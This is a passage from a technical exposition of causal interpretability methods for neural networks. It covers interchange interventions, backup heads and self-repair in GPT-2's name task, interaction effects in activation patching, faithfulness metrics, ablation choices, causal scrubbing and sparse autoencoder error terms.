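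Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole activation's effect alongside that of any learned direction. This is a useful check on the size of the direction's effect, but it can't confirm that the direction is the right one, because in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

### Activations that no input produces

Patching part of an activation can also create combinations of values that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disc. If the disc is centred at the origin and has radius 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Replacing the second entry of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

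Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, push activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later computation. It is "pernicious" if the unnatural activation produces the expected answer through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. The harm also depends on what a patch is used to show. It might be good evidence that a layer affects the answer but poor evidence about how later layers use that layer's output.

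Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether the misleading patches are the ones that produce activations furthest from natural ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to check whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

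On a task about "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying misleading interventions. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the range of values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The test scored at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

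Planted pathways show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. The rate was about 30 per cent in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had deliberately prevented that search from using the main directions known to carry the signal. These rates also exclude any pathways that the test doesn't detect.

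### Completeness and selectivity

Another way to check an intervention is to read the activation afterwards. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) defines two desirable properties of interventions. An intervention is *complete* if it fully changes the target concept, and *selective* if it leaves other concepts unchanged. This sense of "complete" differs from complete mediation, which concerns how much of an effect passes through a variable.

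Canby and colleagues tested both properties in BERT, an older language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target concept was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject ("boy"), and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). They measured each concept with a probe that they had not used to design the intervention. They trained these probes on sentences where the two concepts were independent, so that a probe for one would not rely on the other.

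The scores below are for three of the methods in the last layer, each at its most reliable setting. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of linear classifiers' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Adjusts the activation until a non-linear classifier reads the new value | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear classifiers use | 0.33 | 0.78 |

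No method scored well on both completeness and selectivity in every layer, and strengthening an intervention eventually made it less selective. AlterRep was the most reliable overall in the last three layers, but FGSM and two similar non-linear methods were more reliable in the first nine. INLP's completeness may be low partly because it tries to remove the subject's number. It's easy to imagine "boy" becoming "boys", but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so it's unclear what activation INLP should produce.

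An incomplete intervention leaves some of the old concept in place, which can make part of the effect appear to bypass the concept. An unselective intervention can hide a real bypass because it changes that route too. In the two-feature example, the patch for A is complete but not at all selective, because it changes B just as much as A.

Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that more powerful interventions may cause more "collateral damage". If the model's behaviour then changes, it is hard to tell whether the target concept or the damage caused the change. Measuring selectivity reveals damage only to the concepts researchers check, and Canby and colleagues checked only one.

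### When the labels are confounded

Sometimes the hidden common cause is in the training data. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) studied models that predict named concepts from an image and then predict the answer from those concepts. It used 11,788 photos of 200 kinds of bird, which people had labelled for 312 concepts, such as "has a green back".

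One photo showed a pelagic cormorant in greenish light. The annotator marked its back as definitely green, although the average green-back score for that species was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The light was a common cause of the pixels and the label. A model trained on such labels might learn a "green back" variable that partly measures green light. Intervening on that variable would then change the model's information about both the back's color and the lighting. Recording every activation in the model would not reveal that the label was wrong.

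Bahadori and Heckerman looked for signs of this throughout the dataset. They found that 112 of the 312 concepts could be predicted more accurately from the photo than from the species. If a concept described only the kind of bird, the photo should not have been the better predictor. Its advantage could come from the background or lighting, but it could also come from noise in the labels or real differences between birds of the same species.

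To fix this, they replace each label with its average for the species and train the model on those averages. For the cormorant, the model then predicted 0.11 for a green back. The right species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3 per cent of photos, up from 39.5 per cent.

The method assumes that the hidden causes are independent of the species. This is doubtful for a hidden cause like background, since cormorants are usually photographed near water. Averaging would then preserve part of the confounding. The higher accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts are cleaner, because a full set of species averages can encode the species itself, which is a form of leakage.

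### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $x_1$ while ignoring $x_2$. In the data, the inputs are always both 0 or both 1. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* uses a case like this to argue that causal abstraction can misdescribe how a network works.

A small graph in which $x_2$ causes the output is wrong, but it can satisfy a definition of abstraction that requires only that each intervention on the graph match some intervention on the network. For example, an intervention that sets both inputs at once would match. The mistake becomes visible when the inputs differ. With $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the graph predicts 1 but the network outputs 0.

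One commenter suggested adding the condition $x_1 = x_2$ to the explanation. The post's author replied that this would correct its predictions without making it a good account of the mechanism. Another commenter pointed out that every abstraction depends on assumptions about the inputs, since one can always construct a network that behaves the same on the tested inputs and differently on a new one. The author agreed, but maintained that the graph misdescribes the network even on the original inputs.

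If the network stores $x_1$ and $x_2$ in separate places, we can test which one it uses by intervening on each separately, even if the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Switching between those inputs isn't enough, because both explanations predict the same outputs. When we run the network on (0, 0) and replace only the stored $x_2$ with 1, the output stays at 0, whereas complete mediation by $x_2$ would require it to change to 1. Replacing only the stored $x_1$ with 1 does change the output to 1.

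Complete mediation gives the right answer here because it requires the intervention to set one specified variable and leave the other unchanged. But the test puts the network in a state that no normal input produces, with one stored value at 0 and the other at 1. That is harmless in this simple network, but in a larger one it could activate a dormant pathway.

Concepts inside a language model are also hard to label. We know which input is $x_1$ because it arrives in its own place, but nothing marks a direction in the residual stream as "spider". If spiders and webs always appear together in the prompts, any direction that detects one will detect the other equally well. An intervention might show which direction the model uses, but not whether that direction represents spiders or webs. To find out, researchers need prompts that separate the concepts, such as one about a jumping spider that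 doesn't mention webs and one about a webworm, a caterpillar that spins webs.

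## Backup pathways and interactions between components

Even an intervention that changes only "spider" can have different effects depending on the state of the rest of the network. We could earlier split an effect into 75 per cent through Z and 25 per cent around it because that network was linear, so the two parts added up to the total. In a non-linear network, a variable can appear to explain the whole effect in one experiment and none of it in another.

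### When separate effects don't add up

In the toy network from earlier, Z and U are both copies of X. The table shows the output for every setting of Z and U under two formulas. The top and bottom rows are the ordinary runs with X = 0 and X = 1. Only an intervention can produce the middle rows.

| Z | U | Y = max(Z, U) | Y = 3Z + U + 2ZU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
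| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The earlier formula max(Z, U) is an OR gate. Restoring Z alone in the X = 0 run produces the full total effect of 1, but removing Z alone from the X = 1 run changes nothing. Z's measured effect therefore depends on which experiment is run. The same is true of U, and the output drops to 0 only when both Z and U are removed.

With Y = 3Z + U + 2ZU, the total effect is 6. Starting from zero, Z alone adds 3 and U alone adds 1. The remaining 2 units appear only when both are on, so we can't assign them to either one alone. Removing Z from the X = 1 run lowers Y by 5, and removing U lowers it by 3. These losses sum to 8, more than the total, because each removal also eliminates the shared 2 units. Z's share of the effect is 50 per cent if we measure it by restoring Z and 83 per cent if we measure it by removing Z. Both figures are valid because the interaction makes Z's share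 depend on how we measure it.

The interaction between the two routes is the part that their separate effects leave over. Writing $k(z, u)$ for the output at each setting,

$$I = k(1,1) - k(1,0) - k(0,1) + k(0,0)$$

The interaction $I$ is 6 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 for the second formula and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate. The effect of removing Z equals the effect of restoring it plus $I$. If Z completely mediates the change, both effects equal the total and the interaction is zero. Checking whether the two effects are equal requires patching in both directions.

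### A circuit for finding the right name

The best-known case of a hidden backup comes from the name task in GPT-2 small that Makelov and colleagues later reused. The prompt mentions Mary and John, then repeats "John" as the giver of a gift, so the recipient should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model finds this name. The model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the right name's score was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

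A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching and found 26 heads, in seven classes, that roughly carry out this algorithm.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the position after its first mention |
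| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to produce the name when the name movers are missing |

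Some of these parts have almost additive effects. The S-inhibition heads pass on a name signal, for which name appears twice, and a position signal, for where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in versions of each signal from other sentences and found that the margin was roughly $2.31P + 0.99T$, where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. The average error was 7 per cent of the normal margin. Reversing the position signal alone made the model prefer "John".

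Wang and colleagues then set three tests for the circuit as a whole. They knocked out heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed any sign of which name was repeated.

The test of *faithfulness* is to knock out every head outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. In this test, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's margin.

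As with the sub-circuits discussed earlier, a circuit that contains only one route of an OR gate will pass this test. Wang and colleagues therefore test for *completeness* by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking that the two margins stay close. If the circuit has only one of the two routes, removing that route breaks the circuit while the full model still works. The GPT-2 circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but it failed when they searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time. The gap between the circuit's margin and the model's reached 3.09, almost as large as the original margin. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so Wang and colleagues couldn't tell from the failure what the circuit was missing.

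*Minimality* requires that removing any head in the circuit changes the margin in at least one setting, possibly after other heads have been removed. All 26 heads passed, though removing some of them changed the margin by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. A smaller circuit, without the backup or negative heads, had a margin within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit, whose margin differed by 0.46. But removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

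### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The margin fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had begun to contribute more. The researchers labelled eight of these heads as backups, using a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Four behaved much like name movers, while the other four attended to both names or favoured "John".

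The negative name movers also changed, lowering the score of "Mary" less than before, and one of them started to raise it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) treats this as a separate mechanism from the backup heads' response. The negative heads attend to a name that earlier heads have already promoted and push its score down, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. The backup heads instead attend more to the name and promote it.

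A backup can be almost impossible to find by studying components individually. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation and the same gradient, and that removing either one alone can have no effect. The difference between them appears only after the main pathway is removed.

Gong and colleagues' method removes each candidate head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is without them. This recovered the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they removed other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, with similar damage to the model, the score fell to about 0.40. Researchers therefore need to know which mechanism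 to remove before they can use the method to find its backups.

### Self-repair beyond GPT-2

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain every case.

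McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how later layers' direct contributions to the score of the leading answer changed. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, and sometimes late MLPs, which normally lower the score, lowered it less.

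These two kinds of compensation have different implications for causal sufficiency. Suppose one component adds $x$ to the answer's score and a later one responds by adding $-0.7x$. Their combined contribution is $0.3x$, and $x$ completely mediates it. Removing the first component lowers the score by only $0.3x$, so it looks as if the network has repaired 70 per cent of the damage, even though no path bypasses $x$. A true backup is a bypass path because it gets its information about the answer from the input without going through $x$. The amount of self-repair therefore doesn't measure the size of a bypass.

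Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair of individual heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but replacing its output lowers that score by only 0.2, later computation has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was partial and varied erratically between tokens. On some tokens there was little or none, and on others later computation restored more than was lost, so the model did better without the head.

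Some self-repair is a side effect of how a model scales its residual stream. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is removed. These neurons varied from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

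Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (its value on the opposite statement). They then measured the contribution $E$ of later units, which was close to a straight line:

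$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

When $\gamma$ is negative, the unit counteracts the signal in the ordinary run, and this effect shrinks steadily as the signal weakens, without anything having to switch on. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair comes from opposition that was already present, but weaker evidence that it has a single cause. Ahmad and colleagues tested one task and chose units whose weights linked them to words for truth and falsity. On the name task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the straight-line rule, leaving three unexplained. The constant $b$ also includes information about the statement that reaches the unit by routes other than the chosen neurons, so a unit can both oppose the signal and be part of a bypass.

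Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the ten most important name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the model restored 0.97 units of the margin. Of this, 0.51 came from larger contributions by other components, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and the rest from the change in normalisation.

They also found that compensation shrinks as models grow. In the Pythia family, they removed enough heads from each model to take away 0.5 units of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model compensated fully, while the 12-billion-parameter model was still about 0.38 units short. A second family of models showed the same trend. If it continues, removal experiments should be easier to interpret in large models. However, 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the evidence covers only the name task.

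### Interaction effects in activation patching

Backups are one case of a more general problem, which is that components interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching altered values into a normal run, the more common procedure, measures a component's separate effect plus its interaction with everything that bypasses it. Patching normal values into an altered run measures only the separate effect. In the network with Y = 3Z + U + 2ZU, the first procedure gives 5 for Z and the second gives 3.

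They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|I| \le \lVert\delta_Z\rVert \, \lVert\delta_U\rVert \, C$$

Here $\delta_Z$ and $\delta_U$ are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass when the prompt changes, and $C$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the relevant range. Suppose X in the toy network rises only to 0.5. Z then adds 1.5 on its own, U adds 0.5, and the interaction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Halving the change in X cuts the interaction to a quarter its former size and reduces its share of the total effect from 33 to 20 per cent.

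The interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations. It is zero when changing the prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, and when the later computation only adds their effects. In GPT-2 small, the two patching procedures ranked heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word. On the name task, where all the names were replaced at random, the correlation was about 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

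Researchers compiled 129 small transformers from known programs to test interpretability methods, and 99 of them had no interactions between components. A method that works on these models may therefore fail on a trained one.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that several obvious ways to avoid the problem each have their own failures. One way is to rank components by their separate effects, measured by restoring each one in the altered run, which excludes interactions. This correctly moves the strongest name mover from twelfth place to first, because redundancy had hidden most of its effect. But it drops nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name from the top of the ranking. Removing one induction head from the normal run lowered the margin by 1.08, while restoring it raised the margin by only 0.02, because its signal is of little use unless the other heads also have their normal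 values. All nine heads that detect or pass on the repetition were among the top 26 when ranked by removal, but only one was when ranked by restoration.

Researchers could instead choose more similar prompts, such as the same sentence with the two names swapped. The rankings then agree closely, but they leave out all four induction heads. Those heads contribute almost entirely through interactions, which are suppressed when the prompts are this similar.

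Patching components in groups introduces interactions between the groups. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was removed, so no fixed score for those heads could describe both situations.

The problem also affects simpler parts of a model. In a task about the order of years, removing one early MLP from GPT-2 small reduced performance by 0.374 units, and removing another reduced it by 0.517. Removing both reduced it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum, because each MLP partly made up for the loss of the other. Measuring every combination in a large model is impossible, since the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions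 as evidence about how parts work together, instead of trying to eliminate them.

### Does an inactive backup count against sufficiency?

Consider a network with a backup, B, that operates only when Z is missing:

$$B = X(1 - Z), \qquad Y = Z + B$$

In ordinary runs Z equals X, so B is always 0 and Z supplies the whole output. If we set Z to 0 when X is 1, B becomes 1 and the output doesn't change. For inputs of 0 and 1, any experiment that changes only Z gives the same results as it would in the OR gate.

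Z fails the test of complete mediation, which requires Y to fall to 0 when Z does. This rules out any claim that removing Z would remove Y. For example, if a language model had a route from "webs" to "8" that operated only when "spider" was absent, deleting "spider" would not stop it from answering "8".

This is a weaker objection to a claim about how the model ordinarily reaches its answer. B contributes nothing to any ordinary run, and if we clamp it at 0, Y follows Z exactly. We can reasonably say that Z accounts for the ordinary computation, provided that the claim specifies this clamp. The same defence doesn't work for the OR gate, because U is already 1 in the normal run, and clamping it at 1 keeps the output on whatever happens to Z.

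Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by finding the backup and holding it at its ordinary value. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small for the heads their method selected. When they removed the name movers and froze these heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply, so the heads' response to the removal had been sustaining the answer.

Real backup heads are less clear-cut than B. Rushing and Nanda point out that they also copy names in ordinary text outside this task, so they can be called inactive only on certain inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that even on the name task, removing some of them from the intact model lowered the margin by 0.11 to 0.18 units, compared with 0.29 for the strongest name mover. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. An explanation that leaves these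 heads out as "backups" therefore also omits part of the ordinary computation.

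## Measuring how much a proposed explanation leaves out

An explanation that leaves out the backup heads may still account for most of GPT-2's behaviour on the name task. Few explanations of a trained model will be exactly sufficient, so researchers usually measure how close an explanation comes. They replace everything the explanation leaves out and check how much of the behaviour remains, as in the faithfulness test of the name circuit.

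### The faithfulness score

The usual measure is faithfulness. Let $m$ be the behaviour of interest, such as the model's preference for "8" over "6". Then

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{circuit}}$ is the result on the normal prompt when only the named parts keep their normal values. Most papers call the normal run "clean" and the altered run "corrupted". A score of 1 means the named parts reproduce the whole difference in results between the two prompts, and 0 means they reproduce none of it.

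Take the earlier network with $S = 3Z + U$, which gives 4 on the spider prompt and −4 on the honey prompt. An explanation that names only Z gives U its altered value of −1, so $S = 2$ and

$$F = \frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.75$$

The missing 0.25 is the share of the effect that bypasses Z. If we divided 2 by 4 without subtracting the altered score, we would get 0.5. The 87 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported for the name circuit is this simpler kind of ratio, so it isn't directly comparable with a normalised score.

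*Criterion I2*, part of an online set of standards for mechanistic claims, gives 70 per cent as a standard pass mark. Z would pass, even though a quarter of the effect bypasses it. The same page warns that a circuit might recover 90 per cent of one behaviour and 85 per cent of an unrelated one, in which case the high score reflects general-purpose machinery.

The score can exceed 1, even though its name suggests a proportion. This can happen when the circuit excludes parts that normally reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, as GPT-2's negative name movers do. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

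### What an average can hide

Researchers normally average $m$ over many prompts before calculating $F$, which lets errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose the normal value of $m$ is 4 and the altered value is 0 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's value is 6 on one and 2 on the other. The circuit's average is 4, so $F = 1$, although the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the name circuit's scores varied widely between individual prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of per cent. Scores can get this large when the full model barely prefers either name, because calculating the score then means dividing by a number close to zero.

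The result therefore also depends on whether we average the margins before dividing or divide first and then average the ratios. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. Both sets of margins add up to 4.1, so the ratio of the averages is 100 per cent. The individual ratios are 90 and 500 per cent, which average 295 per cent.

An average can also be high when a circuit fails only on a rare kind of input, such as sentences about romantic objects. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) therefore recommends examining the prompts on which a circuit's output distribution is furthest from the full model's. It tested three circuits this way, and only the one for comparing numbers had no significant failures.

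Testing an explanation on prompts that the full model gets wrong can reveal what the explanation leaves out. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected the name prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total. The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and gave the same answer as the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those that the model got wrong. The task has two possible answers, so the circuit chose the right name on the other 84.8 per cent.

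This gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that had similar margins. Matching the margins matters because models tend to make mistakes when the margin between answers is small. A small discrepancy is then enough to change the answer, so part of the gap could be harmless.

They then searched for the missing computation. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 14 to 75 per cent on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41 per cent of mistakes. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". Replacing this information with what the heads would carry for "snack" restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes.

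The object therefore influences which name the model chooses, and an explanation based only on names and their positions leaves that influence out. This omission matters little for understanding how the model usually succeeds, but a lot for investigating why it failed.

### Choosing the replacement values

A faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the excluded parts. Besides zeros and averages, researchers use resampled values, which come from a run on another prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes optimal ablation, which uses whatever constant does the least damage to the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues tried three of these replacements on the same 26-head circuit:

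| Replacement for the excluded heads | Faithfulness | Model's mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 0.644 | 40.6% |
| Optimal constant | 0.906 | 10.0% |

With resampled values, the circuit looks worst on faithfulness but best on the model's mistakes. Resampling also reduced agreement on the model's correct answers to 91.2 per cent, which makes the result on mistakes less impressive.

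A small example shows why the scores differ. Suppose an excluded variable U is 0 on half of all prompts and 2 on the other half, and later computation adds $U^2$ to the output. Normally, this adds 2 on average. Replacing U with zero adds nothing, and replacing it with its mean of 1 adds 1. Resampling U adds 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2, but the amount added no longer depends on the prompt.

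Miller and colleagues showed how much such choices had affected earlier results. They re-evaluated the name circuit, using mean or resampled values to replace either whole heads or only particular connections between heads. The scores differed substantially from the published 87 per cent, and the version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well over 100 per cent. According to their post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, computing the mean over only about four prompts reproduces the published figure, and larger samples give higher scores.

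They also argued that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. One model they tested was a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeros erase it, so the connection becomes essential. Three automatic search methods recovered the "correct" circuit perfectly, but only when researchers defined correctness using the same kind of replacement as the search.

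The choice of replacement therefore depends on the claim. For the spider prompt, resampling values from other questions about legs preserves whatever makes the model answer with a number, while setting them to zero removes that too. Closely matched pairs of prompts can remove too little. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task where both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them ignores the part of the circuit that copies the name, while mean replacement includes it.

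More recent work shows that a research conclusion can also depend on this choice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacements were resampled values, but in none when they were means, and it disappeared when they were zeros. Other conclusions depend less on the choice. Gong and colleagues found that their method for detecting backup heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across four kinds of replacement, while removing heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

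### Causal scrubbing

Keeping the named parts unchanged gives an explanation a further advantage. If an activation named "spider" also contains traces of "webs", both survive the test, and "spider" gets the credit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a stricter procedure that replaces the named parts as well:

1. Write the explanation as a small causal graph, and match each variable in it to a part of the network.
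2. Choose a prompt at random as the reference, and work backwards from the output.
3. For each part that the graph includes, choose another prompt at random from those that give the matching variable the same value. Use that prompt as the reference when computing the part's own inputs.
4. For each part that the graph leaves out, use the activation from any random prompt.
5. Repeat this for many reference prompts, and compare the average behaviour with the original model's.

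For the spider explanation, the reference might be the prompt about spinning webs. We could take the "animal" variable from a prompt about the animal that bit Peter Parker, and everything else in that layer from the honey prompt. If the variable represents the animal and the model needs nothing else from that layer to answer, it should still answer "8". If the model needs traces of "webs", whether in the variable or elsewhere in the layer, it should perform worse.

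Redwood Research prefers resampling a part's values to replacing them with zeros or means, because the aim is usually to test whether the part carries no relevant information, not whether the network could work without it. Resampled values have the same distribution as ordinary ones but no connection to the current prompt.

The researchers tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Their explanation had three claims:

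- **Claim 1.** Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens.
- **Claim 2.** The first two heads depend only on the first position, which stores the proportion of open parentheses and whether the sequence starts with one.
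- **Claim 3.** The third head depends on whether the nesting depth is negative at each position, reading from right to left.

The results use a scale on which 100 per cent is the original model's loss and 0 per cent is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The researchers concluded that their explanation was reasonable but subtly wrong or incomplete. Scores also fall as an explanation becomes more specific, because each new claim allows more replacements. Tests of the full explanation mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. A vague explanation can therefore outscore a precise one, and an explanation that included the entire network with no account of what any part meant would score 100 per cent.

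A second experiment used scrubbing to find missing pathways in induction, where a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. A simple explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35 per cent of the model's performance. Letting the relevant heads use information from additional routes, such as several preceding tokens instead of one, raised this to 86 per cent.

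The method has several limitations, most of which Redwood Research describes. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It also requires other inputs on which a variable has exactly the same value, and these may not exist if the variable is detailed or continuous.

Scrubbing can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. Suppose a model uses a rule of thumb and a second mechanism that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On prompts where the rule does apply, the second mechanism only lowers performance. An explanation that leaves out this mechanism may then seem to account for all of the model's performance, because scrubbing removes some of the mechanism's harmful effect.

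Breaking a correlation can have a similar effect. Suppose two sources of interference are always equal, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. Resampling them independently reduces the variance to 2, so the scrubbed model has less noise than the real one. The researchers suggest letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the explanation's score the most. If the explanation is complete, the adversary should have nothing important to add.

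Few explanations of larger models would pass even a partial version of the test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that a test that resamples only the excluded parts was much harder to satisfy than one that replaces them with their means, so it used means.

### Learned features and their error terms

These tests require a list of variables, and heads and neurons are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

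$$h = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \epsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. The error term $\epsilon$ is everything the features do not reproduce. Without it, the equation would describe a slightly different model.

The size of the error doesn't determine how much it matters. Suppose an activation is (10, 1), the features reproduce the 10, and the error term contains the 1. The features account for 99 per cent of the activation's squared length, but for none of the behaviour if later computation uses only the second entry.

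Marks and colleagues therefore kept the error terms in their circuits as separate nodes, alongside the features. They studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The error terms made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in its activations. With the error nodes available, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500 of them.

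Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced performance, and no number of features restored it to its previous level. Removing the error nodes from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which finds feature circuits by a different method, reports the same pattern. The behaviour also depended on the features, since removing only a few of them eliminated it even with every error node in place.

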